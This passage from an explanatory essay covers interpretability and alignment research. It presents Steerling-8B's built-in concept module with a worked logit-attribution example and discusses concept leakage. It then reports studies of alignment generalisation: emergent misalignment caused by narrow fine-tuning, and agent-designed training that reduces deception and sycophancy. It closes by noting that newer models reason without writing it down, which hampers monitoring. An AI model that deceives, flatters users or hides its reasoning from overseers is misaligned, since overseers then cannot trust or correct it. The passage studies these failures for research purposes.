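Every method so far looks for concepts in a model that nobody trained to have readable ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the concepts in from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a concept module between the transformer's last layer and the step that computes the logits. The module splits the final activation into contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. Because the step after it is linear, the logit of any word $y$ splits in the same way:

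$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ that of the remainder.

The researchers derived the concepts from text rather than from activations. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, had a language model tag each passage with topics, purposes and tones, and merged about 500 million tags into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to label the training text with these concepts. During pre-training, Steerling-8B learned to predict text and match the concept labels, with a penalty for relying too much on the remainder.

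The attribution at this last step is exact, but it can still explain very little. Suppose the model has to call an act "wrong" or "fine":

| Contribution | To "wrong" | To "fine" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Family | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unnamed remainder | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Logit | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Removing the harm concept lowers the logit of "wrong" by exactly 0.9. If only the two words are considered, the probability of "wrong" falls from 88% to 79%. The family concept contributes nearly as much as harm to the logit of "wrong", but it supports both words equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The unnamed remainder accounts for 65% of the preference for "wrong". Madsen and colleagues accept that a dominant remainder would make such an attribution nearly uninformative, and report that more of the predictions passed through the named concepts in larger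 models.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. A concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which the researchers call concept leakage. The model would still compute the concept's effect on each word correctly, but someone who read only the label would misunderstand it. A moral audit would have the same problem if a concept called "authority" also tracked formal language. The labels also come from a language model, so "fairness" would mean whatever that model tagged as fairness.

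Exactness applies only from the concept module onwards. In the example, an auditor would still need probes or tracing methods to find out why the transformer gave harm a strength of 0.7. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

The module seems to reduce performance only modestly. It has 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect. The researchers therefore trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The approach can't help with existing models, because a developer must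 commit to it before pre-training.

### Whether the changes carry over

A developer can weaken a feature, remove the training examples that strengthened it, or put a named concept where it is easy to adjust. None of these methods guarantees that a model trained to be honest in some situations will be honest in others. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

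This is surprising given the studies of emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand bad answers about cars changed a model's behaviour on almost everything, and training on correct health advice repaired a model misaligned by training on insecure code. The difference may be that those models already had the personas they needed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. Restoring good behaviour would then be easy because the original assistant persona is still there. It would presumably be harder to teach a model a combination of values that no character in its training text had. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

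Better training methods can also make improvements carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults had public benchmarks that the agents could optimise against, so Lindsey's observation is more worrying for faults that nobody can yet measure.

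Internal evidence could show whether training changed a concept that the model uses in many situations or only its answers to familiar questions. In the honesty experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, removing directions for ethical words undid much of the improvement, so the training seems to have generalized partly through those concepts. Lindsey writes that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
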